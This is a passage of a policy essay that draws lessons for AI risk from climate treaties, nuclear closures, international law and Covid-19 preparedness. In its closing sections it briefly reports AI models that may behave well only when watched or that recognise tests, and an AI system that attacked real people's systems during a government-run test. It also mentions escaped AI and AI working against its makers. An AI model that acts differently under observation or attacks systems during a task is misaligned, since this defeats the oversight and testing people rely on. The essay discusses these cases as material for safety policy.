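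Others hope that the best single effort will determine the outcome. One research team might discover a reliable method of control and publish it, or a careful developer in the lead might build AI that could protect people from more dangerous systems. People often use this second possibility to justify staying ahead in the race. But each developer may believe that it is the careful one, and a published method helps only if the others adopt it.

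Gradual loss of human influence fits combined effort best, because it results from decisions in thousands of companies and public bodies. A speaker who says "AI needs a climate treaty" may be thinking of this danger while the audience is thinking of an escaped AI system. For an escaped system, Barrett's analysis suggests something closer to the eradication of smallpox.

### Why Montreal succeeded and Kyoto mostly didn't

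In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer that shields people from ultraviolet light. Scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later, before researchers had confirmed that CFCs caused the hole. Every country eventually joined, and together they have phased out about 99% of the chemicals the protocol covers. Scientists expect most of the ozone layer to recover by around 2040.

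Montreal is therefore a case of prevention under uncertainty, but one that followed a visible warning. Kyoto is less encouraging. The countries that stayed in the protocol met their targets for 2008 to 2012, some by buying credits from others, but worldwide emissions of fossil carbon dioxide were about 50% higher in 2012 than in 1990.

One reason for the difference is that the United States expected to gain far more from the Montreal Protocol than from Kyoto. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein collected estimates for both treaties in 2007. American officials had expected the Montreal Protocol to cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing skin cancer. Even if no other country had joined, cutting American CFCs would have been worth about $1.4 trillion to Americans. For Kyoto, Sunstein cites estimates that the United States would pay $325 billion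 and gain $12 billion. Later research has put the damage from warming higher, but politicians in the 1990s had figures like these.

The industry also had an alternative. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had said it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation made them worth selling, and it expected to profit from them. Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments amended the protocol in 2016 to phase those down too. A fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Finally, the parties agreed not to trade CFCs with countries outside the protocol, so a country that refused to join would lose its suppliers and customers. Kyoto's parties had no comparable way to penalise a country for staying out or leaving, as Canada did in 2011.

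| | CFCs | Carbon dioxide | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Producers** | A few chemical companies | Nearly everyone | A few companies, plus anyone who modifies an open-weight model |
| **Substitute** | Available within years | Expensive in 1997, cheap for many uses now | None for general-purpose AI; narrower systems for some tasks |
| **Gain to the United States from acting alone** | Far above the cost | Far below the cost, on estimates at the time | Possibly very large, if the danger is real and rivals don't take over |
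| **Pressure on outsiders** | Ban on trade | Almost none | Control of advanced chips |
| **Cheating** | Shows up in the air | Shows up in fuel statistics, roughly | Hard to detect without access to data centres |

AI is much closer to CFCs in the number of producers. It might also be closer in how far self-interest favors action, because a country that loses control of its AI endangers its own people. At $10 million per life, a measure that lowered the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $3.4 trillion to Americans alone, about as much as the Montreal Protocol. But officials in 1987 could point to a hole in the ozone layer and count skin cancers, while nobody can demonstrate that a measure would lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 points. The benefit might also be zero if American restraint let a less careful foreign developer take the lead.

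Trade pressure is possible, since very few firms can make the most advanced chips. The United States has restricted their export to China since 2022, but to hold back a rival. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban gave countries a reason to join, because any country that joined could escape it. Chip controls would work in the same way only if a country that accepted the safety rules could then buy the chips.

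The lack of a substitute is the biggest obstacle. Refrigerator buyers don't care which gas is inside, but many AI customers are paying for the system's capability. Detection is also harder, because an illegal training run leaves no trace in the air. When factories in eastern China secretly made and used a banned CFC after 2012, scientists on other continents noticed it in air samples.

### Opposition, lock-in and cheap solar power

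Companies that profit from a hazard have money and a strong reason to fight its prevention, while the people who would benefit are scattered and often not yet born. In 1989 oil, coal and car companies founded the Global Climate Coalition, which campaigned against binding limits and stressed scientific doubts. Exxon's own scientists had few such doubts. In 2023 Geoffrey Supran and colleagues checked the projections these scientists had made since 1977 and found that, on average, the scientists had predicted 0.2°C of warming per decade, which is close to what happened.

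AI companies have been more open about the danger, as Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* notes, and several of their leaders signed the 2023 statement on extinction. But an industry can admit a risk and still oppose a particular law. California's bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully and to assess before release whether they could cause mass casualties. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained that the bill would force developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats" (quoted in Druzin, Boute and Ramsden's *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

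A year later, Newsom signed a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and Anthropic supported it. So the industry is divided, and its objections are not automatically wrong. Someone who makes the politics premise should ask which companies have backed the text of a measure, since a company can express general concern without supporting any particular rule.

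Early choices can also be hard to undo because people build on them. A coal plant runs for about 40 years, and towns, railways and careers grow up around it. In 2019 Dan Tong and colleagues calculated that existing power plants, factories and vehicles would release about 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if used as usual, more than the remaining carbon budget for limiting warming to 1.5°C.

AI hardware creates much less of this kind of lock-in, because companies replace their chips after a few years. This turnover could even help governments. If they agreed that new chips should include a way to check what people use them for, most chips in use would have it within several years. Lock-in is more serious when its source doesn't wear out, as with open-weight models and institutions whose staff have forgotten how to work without AI.

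Emissions finally slowed largely because of clean technology that required little sacrifice. Second Thoughts puts the price of solar panels in 1975 at about 400 times the price in 2023. Governments paid for much of that fall. Germany, for instance, guaranteed high prices for solar electricity from 2000, and China subsidised its factories. But once the panels were cheap, people with no interest in the climate bought them too. This year solar power, wind power and electric vehicles are meeting two-thirds of the growth in the world's energy demand, according to the Global Carbon Project, and half of the emissions they avoid are in China.

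This route avoids the problem of the 50 countries because each buyer gains from acting alone. It is doubtful that AI has an equivalent. Second Thoughts says safe AI is unlikely ever to be economically superior to unsafe AI. That is probably too pessimistic about ordinary failures, since customers will pay more for a system that doesn't delete their files. But customers gain almost nothing from a safeguard against a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people, so somebody else has to pay for it. Public money could make such safeguards cheap enough that developers have little reason to refuse them.

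### Lessons that others have drawn for AI

The most direct attempt to apply the experience of climate policy to AI is a 2026 article in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future. Its author, an energy researcher, draws four lessons. Lawmakers should build guardrails against AI catastrophe even if its probability is small, because it could be irreversible. Data centre developers should consult local communities and give them a share of the benefits, as some wind and solar companies now do. Governments should put part of AI's profits into a permanent fund like those that Alaska and Norway built from oil. They should also plan for displaced workers, with wage insurance, training and perhaps a basic income.

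Only the advice on guardrails is about preventing a catastrophe. It relies on Weitzman's argument that an unlikely disaster can justify an aggressive response. That argument supports cheap measures much better than expensive ones. The researcher calls AI "climate change on steroids", with risks that may be years away instead of decades. If the risks are that close, action is more urgent, but there is less time for the kind of politics that took decades over climate.

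The other three suggestions may be good policy, but they could make prevention harder. The article cites an estimate that local opposition had halted or delayed about $156 billion of investment in American data centres, and a company that shares its profits with the neighbours will face less opposition. A state that pays its citizens from oil revenue has a reason to keep pumping, and a fund that depends on AI profits would similarly give every voter a stake in AI's growth.

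The article's advice to compensate workers who lose their jobs would have a different effect with AI than in climate policy. Coal miners lose their jobs because of the climate remedy, so compensating them makes the remedy easier to pass. Accountants and drivers would lose their jobs because of AI itself. Compensating them is fair, and the article recommends it partly to avoid a public backlash, but that backlash is a source of pressure to slow AI down.

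Its ending is the most useful part for judging the premise about politics. The researcher admits that many good ideas from climate research, including carbon prices, are "resting on bookshelves, gathering dust" at the federal level. Economists have recommended a carbon price for decades, and it has a known mechanism and a measurable target, but Congress has still not passed one.

Second Thoughts advises people worried about AI to build organisations, relationships and public support before they need them. Its example is the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which provided hundreds of billions of dollars for clean energy. Many of the Act's policies were fairly new, but campaigners had spent decades making climate change a prominent issue and building organisations that politicians trusted. That seems right about how large laws pass. But Congress ended much of its support for clean energy three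 years later, so even a patient campaign may win something that doesn't last. The essay also assumes that the really serious risks are not close, which was easier to believe in 2023.

Both pieces assume that useful measures exist or soon will. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, goes further and suspects that AI safety, like climate change, now lacks political will more than technical solutions. Dahlgren's evidence is a remark by Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research group Redwood Research, that about 40 known steps, none especially hard, would probably remove most of the danger of AI working against its makers. If Shlegeris is right, the comparison with climate is close. But he is one researcher, and no one has tested most of those steps on a system more capable than the people controlling it, whereas anyone can check that a wind turbine emits no carbon dioxide.

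### When precaution does harm

In March 2011 a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Japan shut down all its other reactors within 14 months and burned more imported fossil fuel, which raised the price of electricity. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi compared regions where prices had risen by different amounts. Where electricity became more expensive, people used less of it, and more of them died in very cold weather. The economists estimate at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities that hold 28% of the population. That is slightly more than the 1,232 deaths that one count attributes to the evacuation around the plant. If extra deaths occurred at the same rate in the rest of the country, the total would be about 4,600.

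Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors in 2011 and replaced much of their output with coal and gas. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimate that this cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution.

Such figures alone don't show whether the closures were wrong, because the closures may also have prevented accidents. Jarvis and colleagues considered this and concluded that the closures would seem worthwhile only to someone who greatly overestimated the danger of nuclear power. Researchers can estimate that danger because nuclear plants have operated for decades. Advanced AI has no similar record, so a critic can't show in the same way that the harms of precaution would outweigh its benefits.

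The Japanese and German governments neglected to ask what people would use instead of nuclear power. The same question applies to AI. A pause by one careful company might shift its customers to a less careful one, and a ban on AI in medicine would leave patients with doctors who also make mistakes. Both governments also closed reactors in a hurry after a disaster, so their experience is partly a warning about late responses. A government that had decided beforehand which reactors to close after an accident, and why, might have kept the safer ones running.

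### The precautionary principle in law

The Rio Declaration of 1992, which contains the most influential wording of the precautionary principle, says that governments should not use gaps in the science as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures" to protect the environment. It doesn't specify how much governments should spend, and "cost-effective" only means that they should choose the cheapest way of reaching their goal.

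Sunstein has argued that a strong version of the precautionary principle is useless because it forbids everything. Building a nuclear plant carries a risk, and so does burning coal instead. But he accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as regulators look for the least expensive way to get it.

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, gave an opinion on what states owe each other over climate change. The judges held that every state must use all the means at its disposal to prevent significant harm to the climate, whether or not it has joined the climate treaties. In their reasoning, precaution helps to determine how much care a state must take and is not a separate obligation. A state that ignores plausible signs of danger has not taken enough care. The standard is stricter where there is generally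 recognised evidence that serious harm is highly probable.

A state can break this duty before any harm occurs, and any other state can object, as the lawyer Jutta Brunnée explains in *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025). That suits prevention, since nobody could sue after an extinction. But Mayer (2026), in *The ICJ's application of customary international law to climate change mitigation*, finds it unclear what the duty requires and how a court would judge compliance. According to Verfassungsblog, the judges also said very little about why the duty exists and mainly cited their own earlier cases.

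A few months before the opinion, Druzin and colleagues argued that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because of the risk of extinction. They reason that precaution has spread from environmental law to public health and dangerous technologies, and that the human right to life requires governments to protect people from foreseeable threats, including those that private companies create. They compare the risk from AI with the one facing small island states in 1991, whose spokesman said of conclusive evidence on climate change: "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

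The argument made by Druzin and colleagues has several weak points, some of which appear in their own footnotes. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general rule of international law. At least one specialist limits it to the environment. Druzin and colleagues want developers to have to prove that their products are safe, but concede that this reading of precaution lacks sufficient support. The International Court of Justice declined to shift the burden of proof in a 2010 case about pulp mills.

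The climate opinion confirms that states must take plausible risks seriously, which helps the case for preventing AI catastrophe. But the duty it describes protects the environment, and the judges applied a strict standard because climate science is so well developed. Evidence on AI catastrophe is far less developed. The most transferable part of the opinion may be its requirement that states actively seek the scientific information they need to assess a danger. Applied to AI, that requirement would support safety testing and access for outside researchers much more clearly than a ban.

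Even a firm duty would be difficult to enforce against the United States and China, which are home to most of the leading AI developers. Neither country accepts the court's general jurisdiction, so another state could rarely bring them before it, and neither lets individuals take complaints about the right to life to the UN's Human Rights Committee. The European Court of Human Rights can hear such complaints, but only against European states, where few of these developers are based.

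## Using the record of pandemic preparedness

Before 2020, many governments believed they were ready for a pandemic. They had written plans, rehearsed them and stockpiled medicines. Covid-19 tested these preparations in nearly every country at once. The results help us judge two of the five premises, because they show how much damage a late start can do and how willing governments are to pay for protection before they need it.

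### Plans and exercises before 2020

Officials had plenty of warning about a pandemic. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's official list of risks from 2008 to 2020. In September 2019 an international panel set up by the World Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO) warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people.

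Governments had also practised responding to pandemics. In October 2016 about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of severe influenza in Britain. They concluded that the country's capacity was "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic, according to The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*. In 2019 American officials ran Crimson Contagion, a simulation in which travellers brought a new influenza virus from China to Chicago and 586,000 Americans died. That October, about two months before the first cases of Covid-19 appeared, the organisers reported that agencies had been unsure who was in charge and that the country could not make enough masks and ventilators.

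Hallett's *Module 1 report* (2024), the first from Britain's public inquiry into Covid-19, concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. The planners assumed that some illness and death was inevitable, so they concentrated on coping with the consequences instead of stopping the spread. According to City AM's *Covid-19 Inquiry*, nobody had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Ministers virtually abandoned the strategy when the pandemic began.

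Britain had also rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak, so its preparation for "the wrong pandemic" was not just bad luck. In Exercise Alice, also in 2016, officials practised for MERS, a deadlier relative of Covid-19, and asked for work on quarantine and on tracking patients' contacts. An exercise can reveal weaknesses but not fix them, and Hallett found that governments had not learned enough from either exercises or real outbreaks.

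South Korea shows that governments can learn from a small disaster. MERS killed 38 people there in 2015, after hospitals failed to isolate patients and officials were slow to trace their contacts. The government then gave health officials stronger powers to trace contacts and a way to approve new tests in an emergency. In early 2020 South Korea was testing thousands of people a day while Britain was still short of tests. By the end of that year, Covid-19 had killed about 900 people in South Korea and more than 70,000 in Britain, whose population is about 30% larger. Preparedness was not the only reason for this gap, but the reforms addressed problems that Britain then struggled with.

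### Whether high-scoring countries did better

The Global Health Security Index, published by researchers in the United States in October 2019, gave 195 countries a score out of 100 for their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5, Britain second with 77.9 and New Zealand 35th with 54. By the end of 2020, the United States and Britain had some of the highest COVID-19 death rates among rich countries, and New Zealand had recorded 25 deaths.

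Early studies suggested that the index was nearly useless as a forecast. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) compared scores with deaths per million people up to July 2020. Higher-scoring countries tended to report slightly more deaths, though the correlation was weak (0.31). The share of people aged 65 and over was a much better predictor.

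Two flaws in the comparison made prepared countries look worse than they were. Covid-19 was far more dangerous for the old, and high-scoring countries tend to have older populations. They also test more people and record deaths more completely. *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered* notes that *The Economist* estimated more excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times) per head in Russia, Mexico, Turkey and India than in the United States. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, published in 2022, attributes most of the odd result to misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier outbreaks.

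Correcting for these flaws changes the result. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, a 2024 study, compared deaths among countries with similar incomes 300 days after each country's first case. In the official counts, a 10% higher preparedness score was associated with 3% more deaths, which could easily be chance. After adjustment for missing deaths and for age, it was associated with about 10% fewer deaths, with a margin of error from no difference to almost 20% fewer. The association was stronger after 100 days, at 16% fewer deaths. A separate WHO measure of countries' ability to detect outbreaks had the strongest association, which fits South Korea's experience.

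The link between preparedness scores and deaths also depends on when deaths are counted. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) found that in Britain and the larger EU countries, higher index scores were associated with more deaths early in the pandemic, no difference in deaths by the end of 2020, and fewer deaths by July 2021. The first wave struck western Europe hardest, and later waves hit the east, where scores were generally lower.

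Not all the later research favours the index. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, a 2022 study of 177 countries, standardised the figures and still found no link between preparedness scores and either infections or the chance that an infected person died. The study covered the period up to September 2021, so an early advantage may have faded. It did find that countries with higher trust had fewer infections. If the association is causal, raising trust between people to at least Denmark's level in every country would have cut infections by about 40%, and doing the same for trust in government would have cut them by about 13%.

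These studies suggest that preparedness helped modestly, mostly early on, and that the index missed much of what determined the outcome. It counted laboratories, plans and legal powers, but it couldn't show whether leaders would use them or people would cooperate. Anyone who ranks governments or AI companies by their published safety plans could make the same mistake. Testing whether they can carry out those plans would be more informative, for example by asking a company, without warning, to shut down a model.

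### One or two weeks earlier

In May 2020 Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman of Columbia University estimated what would have happened if Americans had started distancing sooner. They fitted a model of the epidemic to reported cases and data on people's movements in each county, then ran it again with every measure starting earlier. In the figures that later researchers quote, acting one week earlier would have prevented 54% of reported deaths up to 3 May, and acting two weeks earlier 89%. Reviewers at Johns Hopkins University objected, in *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, that the model treats all the measures as one package, so it can't show which of them mattered. They also thought the results applied mainly to large cities.

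*Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021), a well-known study of England, estimated that locking down a week earlier could have reduced first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600. The margin of error is wide, with between 10,000 and 33,000 lives saved. Locking down a week later would have raised the toll to about 132,800. Extending the lockdown by two weeks would have prevented only about 8,300 deaths by December.

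*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022) used a simpler method and found a larger effect. It also calculated that an earlier lockdown could have lasted 35 days instead of 69, because there would have been fewer infections to bring down. Early action would therefore have reduced the economic cost as well as the deaths.

| Estimate | Measures one week earlier | Measures two weeks earlier |
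|---|---|---|
| **Pei, Kandula and Shaman**, United States | 54% fewer deaths by 3 May | 89% fewer |
| **Knock and colleagues**, England | 48% fewer deaths by 1 July (about 23,000) | Not reported |
| **Arnold and colleagues**, England | 74% fewer deaths by 1 June (about 34,000) | 93% fewer (about 43,000) |

These percentages are estimates that depend mostly on how fast cases were growing. In the study by Arnold and colleagues, before any measures took effect, confirmed cases grew about 3.8-fold each week, so removing a week of growth leaves about a quarter of them. The researchers assumed that the same share of patients would die, which gives 74% fewer deaths. The calculation is reasonable, but it assumes that people would have complied equally well a week earlier, when far fewer had died. An earlier lockdown also leaves more people without immunity, and Knock and colleagues warn that it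 could have led to a larger second wave unless the government had also acted earlier in the autumn.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry used the estimate by Knock and colleagues in November 2025. Its *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* describes the response as "too little, too late" and argues that the lockdown of 23 March 2020 should have begun a week earlier, which would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England. It also suggests that a compulsory lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if the government had introduced its voluntary restrictions before 16 March.

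In its February 2026 letter *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, the Office for Statistics Regulation objected to the inquiry's executive summary saying that modelling had "established" what would have happened, which it argued modelling can't do. The modellers had also moved the voluntary measures a week earlier along with the lockdown, so the 23,000 lives are not the effect of an earlier lockdown alone. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definitive but stood by the finding that the lockdown came too late, which also rested on other evidence.

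*Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2024) makes the more basic criticism that a fall in cases or deaths after a lockdown would appear in the record whether or not the lockdown caused it. Governments impose lockdowns as a last resort while reported cases or deaths are still rising, and every wave eventually falls. Deaths also lag behind infections, typically by about three weeks, so rising deaths can't show that milder measures are failing.

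Wood and colleagues used daily deaths in ten countries with suitable data to estimate when people had caught the virus. Infections peaked at the start of a lockdown in only two cases, Belgium's first lockdown and Italy's second. In the others, infections peaked earlier or fell without a full lockdown. A survey in England, which asked a random sample of people with antibodies when their symptoms had begun, gave similar results. When Wood and colleagues relaxed Knock and colleagues' assumptions about how quickly transmission could change, the estimated rise in infections up to the eve of lockdown disappeared. They accept that lockdowns probably made infections fall faster.

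They also argue that the measures were too expensive. Even if the whole British response saved 300,000 people with ten years left to live, at a cost of £1 trillion, each year of life cost about £330,000, while the health service normally pays up to about £30,000. But this calculation attributes all the extra borrowing and lost activity to government measures, and in the United States most people who stopped visiting businesses did so by choice.

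The dispute over lockdowns matters less to the premise about lateness than it may seem. Both sides accept that infections were multiplying until at least the middle of March, so whatever stopped them would have saved many lives if it had come a week sooner. If Wood and colleagues are right, it might even have done so at little economic cost. However, all these studies measure the harm done by responding late to something already spreading. The 23,000 deaths are therefore evidence for being able to react within days once an engineered pathogen or an escaped AI system appears, rather than for preventing an AI catastrophe, as an advocate might use them.

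### Why the vaccines came so quickly

The vaccines were the great success of the response. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus in January 2020. The American company Moderna and its government partners designed a vaccine within days and gave it to the first volunteer in March. In December, Britain became the first country to approve and start using a vaccine that had passed large trials. The previous record for developing a new vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that Covid-19 vaccines prevented at least 14 million deaths in their first year.

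Much of the work behind the COVID-19 vaccines was done before the pandemic. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had shown how to alter messenger RNA, which carries instructions for making proteins, so that the body would not react violently to it. Researchers studying MERS had later found a way to hold the coronavirus "spike" protein in the shape that best trains the immune system. Moderna and BioNTech, Pfizer's partner, used both discoveries. Scientists at Oxford had already tested a MERS vaccine in people and adapted the same method to the new virus.

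None of these researchers had predicted Covid-19. They succeeded because they had developed methods that would work against many viruses, whereas Britain's planners had prepared in detail for one. Mengesha and colleagues similarly argue that, for AI, capabilities built for one scenario rarely generalise well. This is a good argument for funding research that doesn't depend on guessing how AI will first go wrong, such as methods for identifying a model's real goals.

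The comparison also has limits, because nobody can test a method for controlling AI systems that don't exist yet in the way doctors tested the vaccines, on tens of thousands of volunteers, with results within months. Even this unusually fast response was too slow for at least 1.8 million people, who died of Covid-19 before the end of 2020. Governments and vaccine funders now want to have vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. That would save many lives in a pandemic, but a response that took 100 days would come too late for a catastrophe that unfolded in a week.

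### Why prevention gets so little money

In 2009, the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra published the best-known study of what voters reward. They compared spending on natural disasters in American counties with the results of presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Yet they estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. The government was spending roughly 15 times as much on relief as on preparedness, and a president who wanted votes had little reason to change that.

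The study covers floods and storms in one country, and it can't show why voters behaved this way. They may not have noticed the preparedness spending, since it was small and its benefits were spread over many years. But the pattern makes sense, because a family that receives a cheque after a flood knows who helped, while one whose house stayed dry may not realise that anybody did.

Politicians can even suffer politically for preparing well. In 2009 France ordered 94 million doses of swine flu vaccine, but the disease turned out to be mild and only about 6 million people got vaccinated. Critics attacked the health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, for wasting money. Over the next decade the government let its stock of surgical masks shrink from about a billion to little more than 100 million, and in March 2020 French nurses ran short of them. Buying the vaccine was reasonable when nobody knew how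 dangerous swine flu would be, but the public judged the decision by its outcome.

Funding also tends to rise after a crisis and then fall. After the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001, the United States gave state and local health departments about $940 million a year to prepare for emergencies. By 2019 this had fallen to about $675 million, before allowing for inflation. Covid-19 brought in far more money, but the same cycle seems to be repeating. In August 2025 the American government cancelled 22 projects to develop messenger RNA vaccines, worth almost $500 million, even though the fastest vaccines of the pandemic used this technology. The United States left WHO in January 2026.

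The record elsewhere is mixed. Britain held its largest pandemic exercise yet in the autumn of 2025, after Hallett recommended holding an exercise at least every three years. In 2022 donors set up a Pandemic Fund at the World Bank to help poorer countries prepare. By the end of 2024 they had pledged roughly $3 billion in total, but WHO and the World Bank had estimated that these countries needed about $10.5 billion more in outside help every year.

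AI policy may partly avoid this problem because companies pay most of the cost of rules for developers, so voters don't have to give up spending on hospitals to fund safety tests. But a regulator who prevents an AI catastrophe will still struggle to get credit for it without proof that they did so. Companies, meanwhile, will be able to point to the products they had to delay.

### The price of stopping outbreaks at their source

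Stopping new viruses from reaching people gets even less attention than preparedness measures such as masks, exercises and vaccine research. Aaron Bernstein and colleagues complained in 2022 that prominent plans for the next pandemic would begin only after people had fallen ill. They proposed closer monitoring of viruses where people and wild animals meet, better control of the wildlife trade, and much less deforestation, because clearing forests brings people into contact with new animals. They estimated that these measures would cost about $20 billion a year, less than a twentieth of the value of the lives lost to new animal viruses in an average year.

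By a rough calculation, these measures would have to prevent only one in eleven pandemics on the scale of Covid-19 to save $20 billion a year on average. The International Monetary Fund put the output lost to Covid-19 at more than $12 trillion by the end of 2024, so saving $20 billion a year would require lowering the yearly chance of such a pandemic by about 0.17 percentage points. That is about one-eleventh of the historical rate of 1.8% a year, based on two pandemics of that size since 1918. Counting deaths as well would lower the requirement further.

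Such a modest target makes the investment look attractive, but nobody has measured how many pandemics these measures would prevent. Researchers can count the forests saved and the markets inspected, but they can't observe a pandemic that didn't happen. Large pandemics are also too rare for a change in their frequency to show up within decades. Jones's estimates for AI have the same gap, since he had to guess how far a given sum would lower the risk. Anyone who rejects prevention for AI because its effectiveness hasn't been measured should reject much of pandemic prevention too.

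The measures would also miss some causes. Nobody has settled whether Covid-19 came from an animal market or a laboratory, and protecting forests would not prevent a laboratory accident. Stricter rules for dangerous experiments might prevent one, and they would cost far less than $20 billion a year. In May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began, President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for the riskiest research of this kind until officials had written new rules.

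### A treaty that isn't in force

WHO's member states agreed to negotiate a treaty on pandemics in December 2021, and they adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding, but it is not yet in force. Countries can't sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing dangerous viruses, and 60 of them must then ratify it before it takes effect.

The annex is difficult to negotiate because each side controls something the other needs. Countries where a new virus appears can share samples and genetic data, which scientists elsewhere need to make vaccines. In return, many poorer countries want a guaranteed share of those vaccines. In 2021 they waited months for Covid-19 vaccines while rich countries bought most of the supply. Under the main agreement, participating manufacturers would offer WHO 20% of their production during a pandemic, at least half of it as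 a donation, with the details left to the annex.

Governments missed their May 2026 deadline to finish the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). In June, WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026) urged heads of government to complete it. In September, negotiators were still discussing what counts as a pathogen "with pandemic potential" (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reported in November that the French diplomat Anne-Claire Amprou was joining the leadership of the talks. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirmed the new target of May 2027.

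Governments made faster progress by changing rules they already had. In 2024 they amended the International Health Regulations, which require countries to report dangerous outbreaks. The changes took effect for most countries in September 2025, but the United States rejected them.

Seven years after the first cases of Covid-19, the main treaty is still unfinished, which is a reason to doubt that governments would agree quickly once AI had done visible harm. It also offers little hope for a treaty before any harm occurs, since negotiators would then be under even less pressure to compromise. The amended regulations are more encouraging. They suggest that it may be easier to add duties to an existing agreement than to negotiate a new one in an emergency, which is a reason to set up basic rules for reporting AI incidents early.

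### Krakovna and Shah on what Covid-19 means for AI

People often hope that if AI improves gradually, society will have time to adjust. In May 2020 the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna argued in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* that this hope depends on institutions using the time well. The post defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it doubles within one year. Even that would be far faster than today's growth, since output growing at 3% a year takes more than 20 years to double.

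Gradual AI progress should bring three advantages, but Krakovna thought governments had wasted the same three with Covid-19. They could have learned from experience, but failed to adapt the lessons of SARS to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. They could have acted on warning signs, but most Western governments did not use the month when the virus was spreading in China to buy protective equipment and expand testing. They could have agreed early that the problem was serious, but in March 2020 people were still calling it "just like the flu". Dismissing the danger seemed more prudent than calling for early action, which looked like panic. Krakovna expected the same with AI, where the risk is less tangible, and concluded that slow progress might not be much safer than fast progress unless institutions improved.

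Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the two cases differ in important ways:

- Covid-19 brought many new problems, such as a worldwide shortage of masks, whereas the underlying causes of misbehaviour in AI would probably stay much the same as systems became more powerful. Shah withdrew part of this point after another commenter noted that governments had also failed at problems they knew about.
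- Most institutions took about two months to act on Covid-19. That was too slow for a virus, but it would be fast enough for AI if the important decisions were spread over several years. Shah added that AI might never create the sense of crisis that made governments act in March 2020.
- People can keep dangerous AI systems from being built, but they can't hope to eliminate new diseases and so have to limit the damage. A fair comparison would therefore look at how well governments had prevented pandemics before anyone knew about Covid-19.

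Krakovna answered that people can prevent some pandemics too, by reducing contact with wild animals and making laboratories safer. Shah agreed that these measures could lower the chance of a pandemic but doubted that governments had obviously neglected them before 2020. Later estimates by Bernstein and colleagues suggest that governments had neglected them.

More than six years on, Shah has been right about the amount of time. Governments have had years instead of weeks, and they have used some of them to set up testing institutes, pass the EU's AI Act and create two international scientific panels. But the AI Futures Project forecasts that AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. If that is right, governments have less time left than the EU took to write its first duties for general-purpose models and bring them into force.

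It is less clear that the causes of misbehaviour have stayed the same. Researchers had long expected that an AI system might behave well only while people were watching. But models' reasoning now often includes the possibility that they may be in a test, so passing a test is less reassuring than it was in 2020. A safeguard that worked on earlier systems can lose its value even if the underlying problem hasn't changed, much as checking travellers for fever missed people who had Covid-19 without symptoms.

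Krakovna was too pessimistic about consensus. The heads of leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and few governments would now call the subject absurd. But people still disagree about the remedy and about the size of the risk, with estimates running from below 1% to about 50%. Warning signs are being detected better than they were in early 2020. When Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people's systems during a test run by a government institute, the institute's researchers recreated the situation to find out why. Britain had no comparable ability to look for Covid-19 in February 2020. But Exercise Cygnus also produced a clear finding, and what AI testers find will prevent harm only if someone has the duty and the power to act on it.

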